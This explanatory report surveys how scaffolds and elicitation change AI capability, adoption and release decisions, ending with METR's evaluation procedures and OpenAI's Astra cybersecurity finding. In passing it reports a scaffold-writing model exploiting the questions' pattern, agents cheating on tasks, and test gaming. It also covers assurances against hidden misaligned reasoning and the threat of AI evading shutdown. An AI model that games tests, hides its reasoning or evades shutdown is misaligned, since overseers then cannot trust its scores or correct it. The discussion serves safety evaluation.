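The result suggests that gains shrink quickly once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* cites it to make much the same point. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed training on demonstrations but not reinforcement learning. METR also left many known techniques untried and expected that there was still substantial room for improvement. It was also easy to elicit the model's capabilities poorly by accident, as two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent on the same model.

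### Scaffolds that strong models write for weaker ones

A more recent paper, *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reports gains far larger than METR's 8 points. Strong models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, without changing its weights. The tasks were 3,900 questions from four tests of theory of mind, which ask what the people in a story know, believe or want. Each strong model received 195 questions with answers, wrote a scaffold, tried it on those questions and revised it. A person then ran the finished scaffold on the full set.

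| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, plain prompt | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of 57 scaffolds | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best scaffold | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold designed by people | 93.9% |

The average scaffold improved the small model's performance by about twice the original gap between the small model and GPT-5.4, and the best scaffold improved it by more than three times that gap. But GPT-5.4 had no scaffold in this comparison, so the table does not show that the small model would beat a larger model given equal scaffolding.

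The most common techniques were simple. All 57 scaffolds put the answer in a form the grader could read, and 56 controlled the randomness of the model's output. Fifty-four identified which test a question came from and adapted to it. Forty-five told the model to reason in steps, and 45 had special handling for negatively worded questions, such as those that ask for the least likely explanation. Scaffolds that handled negative wording scored 9 points higher on average than those that didn't, while scaffolds that asked for steps differed from the rest by less than 1 point. These are only associations, since each scaffold used several techniques at once.

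Much of the improvement came from ordinary code and fixed rules rather than from GPT-5.4-mini. In the best run, they answered 86% of the questions. In a run by Claude Opus 4.7, they answered essentially all of them, and the score was 87.9%. Opus had worked out the pattern behind the questions and written a program that used it to answer them, much as the code interpreter did the multiplication in the earlier example. A compute-equivalent gain for the small model would mean little here, because the small model answered so few of the questions.

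GPT-5.4-mini also wrote scaffolds for itself, which raised its score to between 65.6% and 70.6%, above plain GPT-5.4. This is better evidence that the small model had unused ability, although it too had the 195 solved questions to learn from.

The gains were smaller for a stronger model. In a matched comparison of five scaffold writers, GPT-5.4-mini gained 26 points on average, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started at 76.1%, gained 11. Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from a single test, and the scaffold lowered its score in 9 of 20 cases. Qian and colleagues found that the size of a gain depended strongly on how much the model could still improve on that test.

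### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer research on software progress mostly measures something broader than elicitation. The closest figure for elicitation alone is Epoch AI's estimate that reasoning training lets a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training. Epoch AI says the factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by test. The estimate also includes the effects of reinforcement learning, which may teach new abilities as well as draw out existing ones, so it doesn't isolate elicitation.

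*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts post-training methods separately, as a "purported" threefold yearly gain in effective training compute. It leaves this gain out of its main calculation, but notes that including it would raise projected growth in AI research effort from 25-fold to 75-fold a year. The higher figure assumes that the post-training gain multiplies with all the others, but the results on combining methods give little reason to expect this.

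*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates improvements in algorithmic efficiency by placing scores from many tests on a common scale. A model's score depends on its pre-training, its post-training and how the testers ran it, so such an estimate alone does not show how much each contributed.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates of efficiency progress. It also cites falls in the price of a given level of performance by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but these reflect cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and the training of small models on the output of large ones.

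In pre-training, an improvement can be worth more at one scale than at another, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extends the compute-equivalent gain to cover such cases. A single multiplier then holds only for the amount of compute at which someone measured it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* discusses an estimate in which a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came mostly from scale-dependent improvements, with only about 2.6-fold from improvements that work equally well at every scale. If elicitation methods behave similarly, a gain measured on GPT-3 is of little use for predicting the gain on a model with thousands of times the compute.

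None of these estimates isolates how much elicitation contributes each year. Lifland and colleagues describe a way to measure this by testing each year's models with each year's methods, but they did not have the data to do it. Comparing models tested with the same methods would show what better models add, and comparing methods on the same model would show what better methods add.

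## How quickly developers adopt these methods and build them into training

Developers once took years to turn a new elicitation method into a product, but since late 2024 they have often matched rivals' new features within two to six months. AI companies also train new models to do without help what earlier models did only with a prompt or a scaffold. Businesses that build on those models are more cautious and mostly rely on prompts and fixed workflows. Fast adoption does not guarantee improvement. When researchers tested 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold with the same model, the later releases did not solve significantly more tasks.

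### From discovery to product

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected users in June 2020. Within two months, several of them had independently found that the model did better when it wrote out its reasoning. Wei and colleagues published their paper on chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Developers had trained models on written reasoning before, but o1 was the first major product built around it. DeepSeek previewed a rival, R1, in November 2024. Google released its first reasoning model in December, and Anthropic released its first in February 2025.

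Tool use began with papers such as OpenAI's WebGPT (December 2021), which described a version of GPT-3 that could search the web. In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins that connected ChatGPT to outside services, and in June it let developers describe their own functions for a model to call. Connecting 10 products to 20 tools would still need 200 separate connectors, one for each pair. With a shared format, each product and each tool needs only one piece of software, for a total of 30. Anthropic published such a format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced support in April. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven scaffolds, nearly all of them for coding, and found that eight supported MCP by July 2026.

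*Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) dates the original SWE-bench test to October 2023. The start-up Cognition demonstrated its coding agent Devin in March 2024, a few weeks before Princeton researchers released SWE-agent. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the dates for OpenAI's and Google's coding scaffolds.

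| Method | Event | Date | Months since previous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | GPT-3 users discover it | By August 2020 | |
| | First chain-of-thought paper | January 2022 | 17 |
| | OpenAI previews o1 | September 2024 | 32 |
| | DeepSeek previews R1 | November 2024 | 2 |
| Tool use | OpenAI publishes WebGPT | December 2021 | |
| | OpenAI announces ChatGPT plugins | March 2023 | 15 |
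| | Anthropic publishes MCP | November 2024 | 20 |
| | OpenAI adopts MCP | March 2025 | 4 |
| Coding agents | Researchers publish SWE-bench | October 2023 | |
| | Cognition demonstrates Devin | March 2024 | 5 |
| | Researchers release SWE-agent | April 2024 | 1 |
| | Anthropic previews Claude Code | February 2025 | 10 |
| | OpenAI releases Codex | April 2025 | 2 |
| | Google releases Gemini CLI | June 2025 | 2 |

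The early delays seem to have come from limited access and weak models rather than a shortage of ideas, since several people discovered step-by-step reasoning independently. OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind a waiting list until November 2021, and in 2020 written steps helped the model only unreliably. Weak models also held back coding agents. When SWE-bench came out, the best system solved about 2% of its problems, too few for a useful product. Anyone could try the step-by-step prompt at once, but part of the 32 months before o1 went into making reinforcement learning on long reasoning work.

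These lags depend on which event they are counted from. The delay before ChatGPT plugins falls from 15 months to one if it is counted from Toolformer, published in February 2023. A short gap between two products may also understate how long the second took to build. DeepSeek, for example, may have been working on reasoning models before it saw o1. Still, the dates suggest that once one company has shown that a method works in a product, its rivals usually follow soon after.

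### What businesses use

AI companies sell their models to thousands of other businesses, which decide for themselves how to elicit what they need. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams at such businesses and surveyed 306 practitioners for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They focused on the 86 survey responses that described an agent already in use or in a pilot.

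| Practice | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Uses models without further training | 14 of 20 | Interviews |
| Uses fine-tuning on demonstrations | 5 of 20 | Interviews |
| Uses a model trained with reinforcement learning | 1 of 20 | Interviews |
| Follows a workflow that people laid out in advance | 16 of 20 | Interviews |
| People write the prompts by hand | 34% | Survey |
| People write the prompts with a language model's help | 45% | Survey |
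| Software optimises the prompts | 9% | Survey |
| Takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | Survey |

Most of these agents therefore have much less freedom than a coding agent such as Claude Code. One system that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each step but cannot change the order. Teams told the researchers that they limited this freedom to make the agents more reliable.

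The interviewed teams mostly avoided fine-tuning because it takes a lot of work and they may have to repeat it when the model changes or a better one comes out. Two teams also said that off-the-shelf models already did what they needed. Of the five teams that fine-tuned on demonstrations, four combined the fine-tuned model with an off-the-shelf one. However, three of the four teams with strict limits on response time used further training.

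Prompts and scaffolds can also tie a team to a particular model. Engineers adjust them to that model's behavior, so switching to a newer model may break a workflow. Pan and colleagues found that some teams kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. Elicitation that improves results from a current model can therefore delay a business's move to a better one.

Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no fixed set of test cases and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials comparing two versions of a product. Without one, a team may struggle to tell whether a new prompt or tool has helped. The survey drew heavily on the researchers' own networks and on events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the survey's percentages as estimates for the whole industry. Their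 data also predate the models of 2026, which can work for much longer without help.

### Rapid releases without clear improvement

Companies that make coding scaffolds change them often and copy one another's features. Barbaste and colleagues compared the April and July 2026 source code of eight scaffolds. In that time, OpenAI's Codex adopted Claude Code's terms for hooks, which are points where a user's own code can run, such as just before a command. Codex also gained the ability to import settings and past sessions from Claude Code, and OpenHands began reading Claude Code's plugin format.

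Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured how often five open-source coding scaffolds released new versions, as a first step in testing whether this activity improves agents. The scaffolds ranged from 1.5 releases a week for OpenHands CLI to 18 for OpenCode. Two ordinary developer tools, VS Code and GitHub CLI, averaged 0.8 and 0.6 a week.

The highest rates probably include many nightly and preview builds, which few people use. The researchers counted 288 releases of Qwen Code, a scaffold from the Chinese company Alibaba, in 201 days. But they excluded nightly and preview builds from their experiment, which left only about 44 versions. That is roughly 1.5 a week, about twice the rate for VS Code, compared with twelve times when all releases are counted.

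In a test on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 35 successive versions of Qwen Code, all running the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, attempted each task twice, for a total of 3,500 attempts. The average success rate was 30.5%, and individual versions scored between 23% and 39%. Scores did not rise significantly in later versions (rank correlation 0.208, *p* = 0.231), and one of the earliest versions scored highest.

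Token use rose much more clearly. The first nine versions used an average of 391,000 tokens per task, and the latest used about 668,000, partly because newer versions took 18% more turns and started with about 8% more text, which the scaffold sent again at every turn.

Token use sometimes rose suddenly. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4 and used 52% more tokens, but both versions solved 26% of the tasks. The new version included rewritten search tools and changed how the model received search results. Those changes passed all the project's automated tests, which checked whether the software worked but not how well the agent performed.

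Small differences between versions may be due to chance. Two runs of the same version disagreed on about 12% of tasks. A rough calculation from that figure suggests that chance alone would spread 35 scores over about 10 percentage points. The actual spread was 16 points, so some versions probably performed differently, though later versions were not consistently better. Versions with a larger share of new features also tended to score higher and cost more.

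The experiment could have missed some improvements. It stopped every attempt after 10 minutes, which may have penalised later versions for taking more turns. It also used only one model, and Alibaba may have adjusted later versions of the scaffold for newer models. Many changes had other purposes, such as translating the interface into more languages. The result is good evidence that frequent releases did not make this scaffold much better at fixing bugs with this model, but it covers only one product.

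### How a model absorbs a scaffold's work

A developer that owns both the model and the scaffold can use the scaffold to improve the next model. For example, a scaffold might prompt a coding agent to run a project's tests before submitting a fix, because the agent often skips this step. The developer could then train the next model to run the tests without the prompt.

1. The developer runs the agent with the reminder on thousands of bug reports and records every action and result. Such a record is called a trace.
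2. Software checks which fixes work.
3. The developer fine-tunes the next model on the successful traces, with the reminder removed from them. Alternatively, it uses the outcomes as rewards in reinforcement learning.
4. The new model more often runs the tests without the reminder.
5. The developer removes the reminder from the scaffold, which makes each task slightly cheaper.

Developers similarly trained models to think step by step without being asked. They also train models to work with particular scaffolds, as OpenAI did with its version of GPT-5 for Codex. A scaffold becomes less useful once the model does unaided what the scaffold used to make it do, whether the training taught the model new abilities or drew out existing ones.

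Training can replace only some parts of a scaffold. A model can learn when to run a test, but it still needs software to execute the command. Training also cannot give a model access to a private database or to a file that someone changed this morning. Developers can therefore expect to remove reminders, plans and set routines from a scaffold sooner than they can remove the tools.

### Testing which parts strong models still need

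*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), a paper from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, tested this division between tools and routines. It used MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from the website Kaggle. In each one, the agent builds a machine-learning system that makes predictions from data, and it can earn a medal by meeting the standard that human competitors had to meet. Researchers have built elaborate scaffolds for this work, with search procedures, teams of agents and separate memory systems.

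The study began with the simplest choice, whether to let the model work directly on a computer. In one version, the model received a description of the data and wrote a complete program as text. The scaffold ran the program and returned any error message. In the other, the model could open files, run commands and fix its own code as it went. The model had six hours in both versions. Direct access produced the largest improvement in the study. It greatly helped the strong open models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and also helped the weaker Gemma 4.

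Next, they gave the agent 24 hours and tried four rules for choosing which earlier solution, if any, to improve. One rule always continued from the latest solution, and another from the best so far. A third balanced good solutions against less explored ones, and the fourth started from scratch each time. No rule was significantly better than another. The largest average difference was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +6.6.

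GLM 5.2 won significantly more medals when it managed the whole 24 hours itself than it did under any of the four rules. The researchers gave it one long session, a few simple tools and an occasional instruction to keep working. They then added other agents to the single session and tested each arrangement on 14 competitions.

| Arrangement | Medal rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in one session | 55.7% | 48.2% to 62.9% |
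| One agent that can delegate to helpers | 45.2% | 38.1% to 54.8% |
| Three agents working separately | 52.4% | 42.8% to 61.9% |
| Three agents that send one another messages | 33.3% | 23.8% to 40.5% |

None of the additions gave a significant benefit, and messages between agents appear to have worsened results. Much of the decline came from agents submitting the wrong entry. Counting each run's best entry instead of the one the agents selected raised the medal rate with messages to 53.0%, against 60.4% for the single agent.

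The single session also compared well with four published scaffolds. On a larger set of 30 competitions, GLM 5.2 earned medals in 62.5% with the single session and 47.1% with the best published scaffold. No published scaffold was significantly better than the single session with any of the strong models. Only the smaller Gemma 4 31B showed a possible benefit. Its average medal rate was higher with MLEvolve, a search-based scaffold, but the intervals overlapped, so the difference may be due to chance.

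Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training models as coding agents has replaced much of what these scaffolds used to provide. This is a hypothesis, because they did not test models that differed only in that training. The stronger models may also have had better pre-training or handled long conversations better. The researchers found that direct computer access helped the final versions of DeepSeek V4 more than the preview versions, which would support their explanation if the versions differ mainly in post-training.

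Kaggle competitions also suit this kind of agent. They are public, so models may have seen solutions during training, though the researchers checked for this. The single session did no worse on NatureBench, a newer set of scientific tasks, but Hu and colleagues found that elaborate scaffolds still helped strong models rebuild whole programs. Scaffolds may also still save money. With GLM 5.2, model use cost about $12 per run for the single session and about $2 for a published scaffold called AiScientist, which started fresh conversations instead of resending one growing history. Renting the graphics processor for 24 hours cost $24 to $85, more than either.

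### Training a scaffold's habits into a model

In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to move the benefits of a scaffold into a model's weights. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on spreadsheet work, tasks involving several apps, and a chemistry task in which the model names the ingredients for making a molecule.

Ye and colleagues used a second agent to translate a specialised scaffold's guidance into actions the model could take without the scaffold. It would be simpler to record the model working in the scaffold and train it on the successful traces, but the model might then try to call tools that are no longer available, such as a spreadsheet tool.

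1. An automated procedure improves a specialised scaffold for each type of task.
2. The researchers turn its tools, rules and stored advice into a private guide for a reviewing agent.
3. The small model works in a minimal scaffold with only a command line. Before each of its actions runs, the reviewer checks the action against the guide.
4. The reviewer approves a sound action or replaces a poor one with the smallest correction that works in the minimal scaffold. If the model tries to finish too soon, for example, the reviewer may substitute a command that checks the work.
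5. The researchers fine-tune the small model on the approved and corrected actions. They leave out the review itself.
6. The trained model works alone in the minimal scaffold.

| System | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original model, minimal scaffold | 23.3% |
| Original model, specialised scaffolds | 41.7% |
| Trained model, minimal scaffold | 44.3% |

The trained model therefore kept all of the scaffolds' average benefit after the researchers removed them. It also used 27% to 86% fewer tokens, depending on the task. The researchers identified 28 habits that the scaffolds had produced and the original model lacked, such as particular ways of checking work. On average, the trained model recovered 82.3% of these habits.

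The reviewer's guide seems to have mattered. In a separate comparison, training with guided review gave a success rate of 30%. Four alternatives, including direct traces from a stronger model and review without the guide, gave between 3% and 15%. The small model therefore probably did not improve only by copying a better one.

The test questions were new, but they came from the same three kinds of work as the training tasks, so the experiment does not show that the habits would carry over to other work. It also does not show that the method would help a leading model as much. Training can make a model better with familiar scaffolds without making it better in general. Ye and colleagues cite a study of coding agents by Le and colleagues in which training across several scaffolds did not improve results in a minimal scaffold that the training had left out.

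### Automated scaffold design

Harness-Zero starts with a scaffold that software has improved, and such software may speed up the whole process. Engineers usually improve a scaffold by reading failed runs, changing something and trying again. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave this work to a coding agent.

1. The system tests a few existing scaffolds and saves their code, scores and complete traces in files.
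2. The coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, searches the files for likely causes of failure and writes new scaffolds.
3. The system tests the new scaffolds and adds the results to the files.
4. After about 20 rounds and 60 scaffolds, the researchers test the best ones on questions that the agent never used.

The resulting scaffold raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on three text-classification tests to 48.6%, from 40.9% with the best scaffold designed by people, while adding less than a quarter as much text to the model's input. Most of the gain came from LawBench, where the score rose from 29% to 45%. On a chemistry test, accuracy fell from 16% to 14%. At least some improvements found this way worked for more than one model. A scaffold designed the same way for mathematics raised scores on 200 olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models that the search had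 not used.

The search worked much better when the coding agent could see complete traces. With only earlier code and scores, its scaffolds had a median accuracy of 34.6% on the classification questions used for the search. Adding written summaries raised this to only 34.9%, but complete traces raised it to 50.0%. A trace may show why a scaffold failed, for example because it retrieved the wrong legal case three steps earlier, while the agent can see from a score only that it failed.

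In Meta-Harness, a strong model designs scaffolds for other models. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) instead has each model improve its own scaffold. The model attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups the failures by cause. The same model then proposes several small changes, each aimed at one cause. The system keeps a change if it improves results on at least one of two groups of tasks without worsening them on the other. For example, GLM-5's environment settings disappeared between commands, so the useful changes included a way to preserve them.

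All three models improved on all three tests. On command-line tasks whose traces the model had not seen, GLM-5 rose from 42.9% to 57.1% and MiniMax M2.5 from 40.5% to 61.9%. But the system had used the scores on those tasks to decide which changes to keep, so they were not an independent test, and some of the gain may be luck. The percentages are also consistent with a total of only 42 attempts, which would mean GLM-5 gained six successes.

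Automated design did not help every strong model either. In tests by Ye and colleagues, an automatically improved scaffold raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 16 points on chemistry tasks and 1 point on spreadsheet tasks, but lowered it by 1.8 points on tasks that involved several apps.

These studies measured scores and did not establish whether automation shortens the development cycle. Automation could shorten it by fitting a scaffold to each new model without weeks of work by engineers. The time saved would depend on how long the tests take. Suppose a search needs 20 rounds and runs each round's tests in parallel. If each test takes 10 minutes, as bug repair might, testing takes a little over three hours. If each takes 24 hours, as in the Kaggle experiments, testing takes at least 20 days. Testing 60 scaffolds on each of 30 competitions would also require 1,800 days of graphics processor rental,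 costing roughly $43,000 to $153,000 at the prices that Brilliantov and colleagues give.

Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved. These agents can now design scaffolds whose traces help train the next model. Developers have begun to combine scaffold design with model training. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes HarnessX, a system in which training the model while changing the scaffold added 4.7% to the gain from changing the scaffold alone.

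For many businesses, scoring results is the main obstacle. Software can check a bug fix in minutes, but a team that automates insurance requests may wait weeks to learn whether the insurer approved them. An automated search cannot rank 60 scaffolds for such a team until someone builds a set of cases with known answers. One interviewed team had spent months collecting and labelling data to build such a set.

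## Whether these methods bring releases forward or hold them back

Elicitation can bring releases forward by letting companies build new products around existing models, but it also strengthens the safety tests that can delay a release. So far, AI coding tools have increased how much code people write far more than how much software they release. The best-documented delay, that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, seems to have been due more to the new model itself than to any new way of eliciting its abilities.

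### New products from existing models

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. On 29 September, it added an appendix about a product called dots to the system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents that run on Astra and use existing model and agent capabilities. By that account, OpenAI had a new product less than four weeks after releasing Astra, without having to train another model. The dates do not show how much more people can do with dots than with Astra alone.

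Coding tools offer a better chance to separate the effect of the software from that of the model. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. A same-year comparison group might have included people already using AI privately.

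GitHub launched Copilot's autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, in June 2022. As far as Demirer and colleagues know, its model did not change until February 2023. People who adopted it in the first three weeks made more commits (saved sets of code changes), but the effect did not grow after an initial spike. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the effect fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The researchers conclude that better models drove the later gains more than practice with the tool did.

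That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the model's effect. Anthropic kept changing Claude Code's scaffold during the same months, and an autocomplete tool does a different job from an agent. The gain at launch also came from a scaffold and a model together. In METR's test, Claude Code did not give Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than a simple loop did. Claude Code's main contribution may therefore have been to make an agent easy for many developers to use in their own projects, rather than to make the model more capable.

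### From a passed test to an accepted change

Elicitation can raise a benchmark score without making a product equally useful. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested this with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Four maintainers from three open-source projects, who decide which changes those projects accept, reviewed 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

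Maintainers do not always agree with past decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this figure, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke different parts of the code or did not fix the original problem.

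As models improved, the maintainers' acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark scores. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. When METR counted only models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year and could easily have been due to chance.

Part of the gap between passing and acceptance may come from incomplete elicitation. Each agent had one attempt in one scaffold, while a human developer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks that better prompting and other elicitation could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards. It did not test this, so nobody knows how many of the 24 points a better scaffold would recover.

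### From more code to more software

An accepted change still has to become part of a product that people can use. Demirer and colleagues measured output at six stages of this process for three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table shows output after a developer adopts all three, as a multiple of the output the researchers would expect without them.

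| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but the figure for commits includes agents that work alone and the figure for releases does not. The rise in commits combines 36% from autocomplete, 109% from agents working alongside developers and 34% from agents working alone. The rise in releases combines 10% from autocomplete and 20% from agents working alongside developers. According to Eastwood's summary for MIT's business school, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone because those agents cannot release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%,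 still almost five times the rise in releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work such as review and testing. If the incoming output grows by a factor *A* and the human work stays the same, the stage's own output grows by a factor of

[*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

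Here *θ* is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when the incoming output rises by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily extra incoming output can replace human work. The researchers' results fit a *σ* of 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the stage's output rises by 24% when the incoming output grows 2.8-fold, and would rise by only 26% if the incoming output grew without limit.

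In this model, a scaffold that makes an agent write code faster soon stops helping, because people cannot review and test all the code. A modest improvement at a later stage, such as review, could bring a release forward more than a large improvement in code writing.

The study also covers Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, an older site for downloading software. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, though it changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has so far not risen on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

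Developers may adopt AI tools when they are about to get busy anyway, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI for comparison. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise of about 23%. The 109% rise for agents working alongside developers is much larger than either. The estimate for releases is less certain than the one for commits, because it covers only the minority of developers who had released something in the weeks before adopting the tool.

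METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also finds that recent models speed developers up, whereas those of early 2025 had slowed experienced open-source developers down. But METR no longer considers its randomised trials reliable. Some developers declined to take part, or left out certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed that work up, so the true benefit was probably larger than the trials measured.

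None of this research shows how much elicitation alone adds to accepted or released work. METR's maintainer study used one scaffold with different models. Demirer and colleagues studied commercial products, whose models and scaffolds changed together. To isolate elicitation, researchers would have to give developers the same model in different scaffolds and count what they release.

### How elicitation becomes part of a safety test

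The scheme for sorting a model's failures is part of METR's 2024 guidelines, which set out a procedure for estimating, without trying every method, what people could get a model to do after its release.

1. The evaluator divides the tasks into a development set, for improving the agent, and a test set, for the final measurement.
2. The evaluator fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, if it does not already do so reliably, and puts it in the best available scaffold. At a minimum, the agent should be able to reason in writing, use a command line and manage a long history.
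3. The evaluator runs the agent on the development set and sorts the failures. Spurious ones, such as crashes and refusals, all need fixing. The evaluator also works on the other major types, but may stop after the five most important if new types keep appearing.
4. The evaluator runs the test set, fixes any remaining spurious failures or counts them as successes, and leaves the "real" ones in the score.
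5. An outside reviewer reads the records of the failed runs and checks that the evaluator was entitled to leave each failure in place.
6. The evaluator reports the result with a safety margin for what more elicitation, larger models or more time could add, and declares that the margin is large enough.

Step 4 can change the outcome of a safety decision. Suppose an agent completes 10 of 20 tasks. Of the failures, three are crashes, two are refusals and five are reasoning mistakes. The raw score is 50%, but METR's procedure counts the crashes and refusals as successes, which raises the score to 75%. If the developer has promised to add extra safeguards once the score reaches 60%, it would have to add them only under METR's procedure.

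The guidelines also list warning signs. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set may mean the evaluator has fitted the agent to particular tasks. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If the score falls sharply after an evaluator removes or repeats runs, METR treats this as evidence that someone is gaming the test.

### What METR asked OpenAI to confirm

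An outside evaluator may not know about every method that the developer has found. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in late 2025, it therefore relied on assurances from the company. OpenAI told METR that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities;
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool that it knew would drastically improve performance;
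- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.

METR did not verify these statements and assumed they were true for its assessment. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report before METR could publish it. The assurances are still useful, because they commit the company to specific claims that later evidence could contradict. But if OpenAI had itself overlooked an elicitation method, it could have given every assurance honestly and METR's result would still have been too low.

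From the checks it could run, METR estimated that the model had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting successful cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR also allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, but found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million.

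The largest difference came from the scaffold. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the estimated horizon was less than an hour. METR could not run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, an evaluator who used only Codex might have reported less than half the ability that METR found.

METR then added a margin for future progress. It extrapolated the past growth in OpenAI's time horizons, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had similarly capable models before it released this one, and took a value near the top of the resulting range. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours. It judged a 20-hour horizon too short for either of the two dangers it was assessing, which were AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold and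 AI surviving on its own while evading shutdown.

METR concluded that the model and similar successors over the next six months posed little risk of this kind, unless progress suddenly accelerated. Careful elicitation therefore supported going ahead in this case, though it can also give a developer reason to wait.

### How a capability finding changed Astra's release

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets capability levels at which the company must add safeguards. The highest, Critical, can require them during development as well as before release. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks for them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new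 kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. This wording does not specify a scaffold or a computing budget, so testers have to choose them.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It based this on several days of internal tests and on experts' assessments. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and used monitoring software to check the model's reasoning and actions wherever it ran as an agent.

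On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. The company wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over the previous several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It released the model two days later but limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give defenders wider access later.

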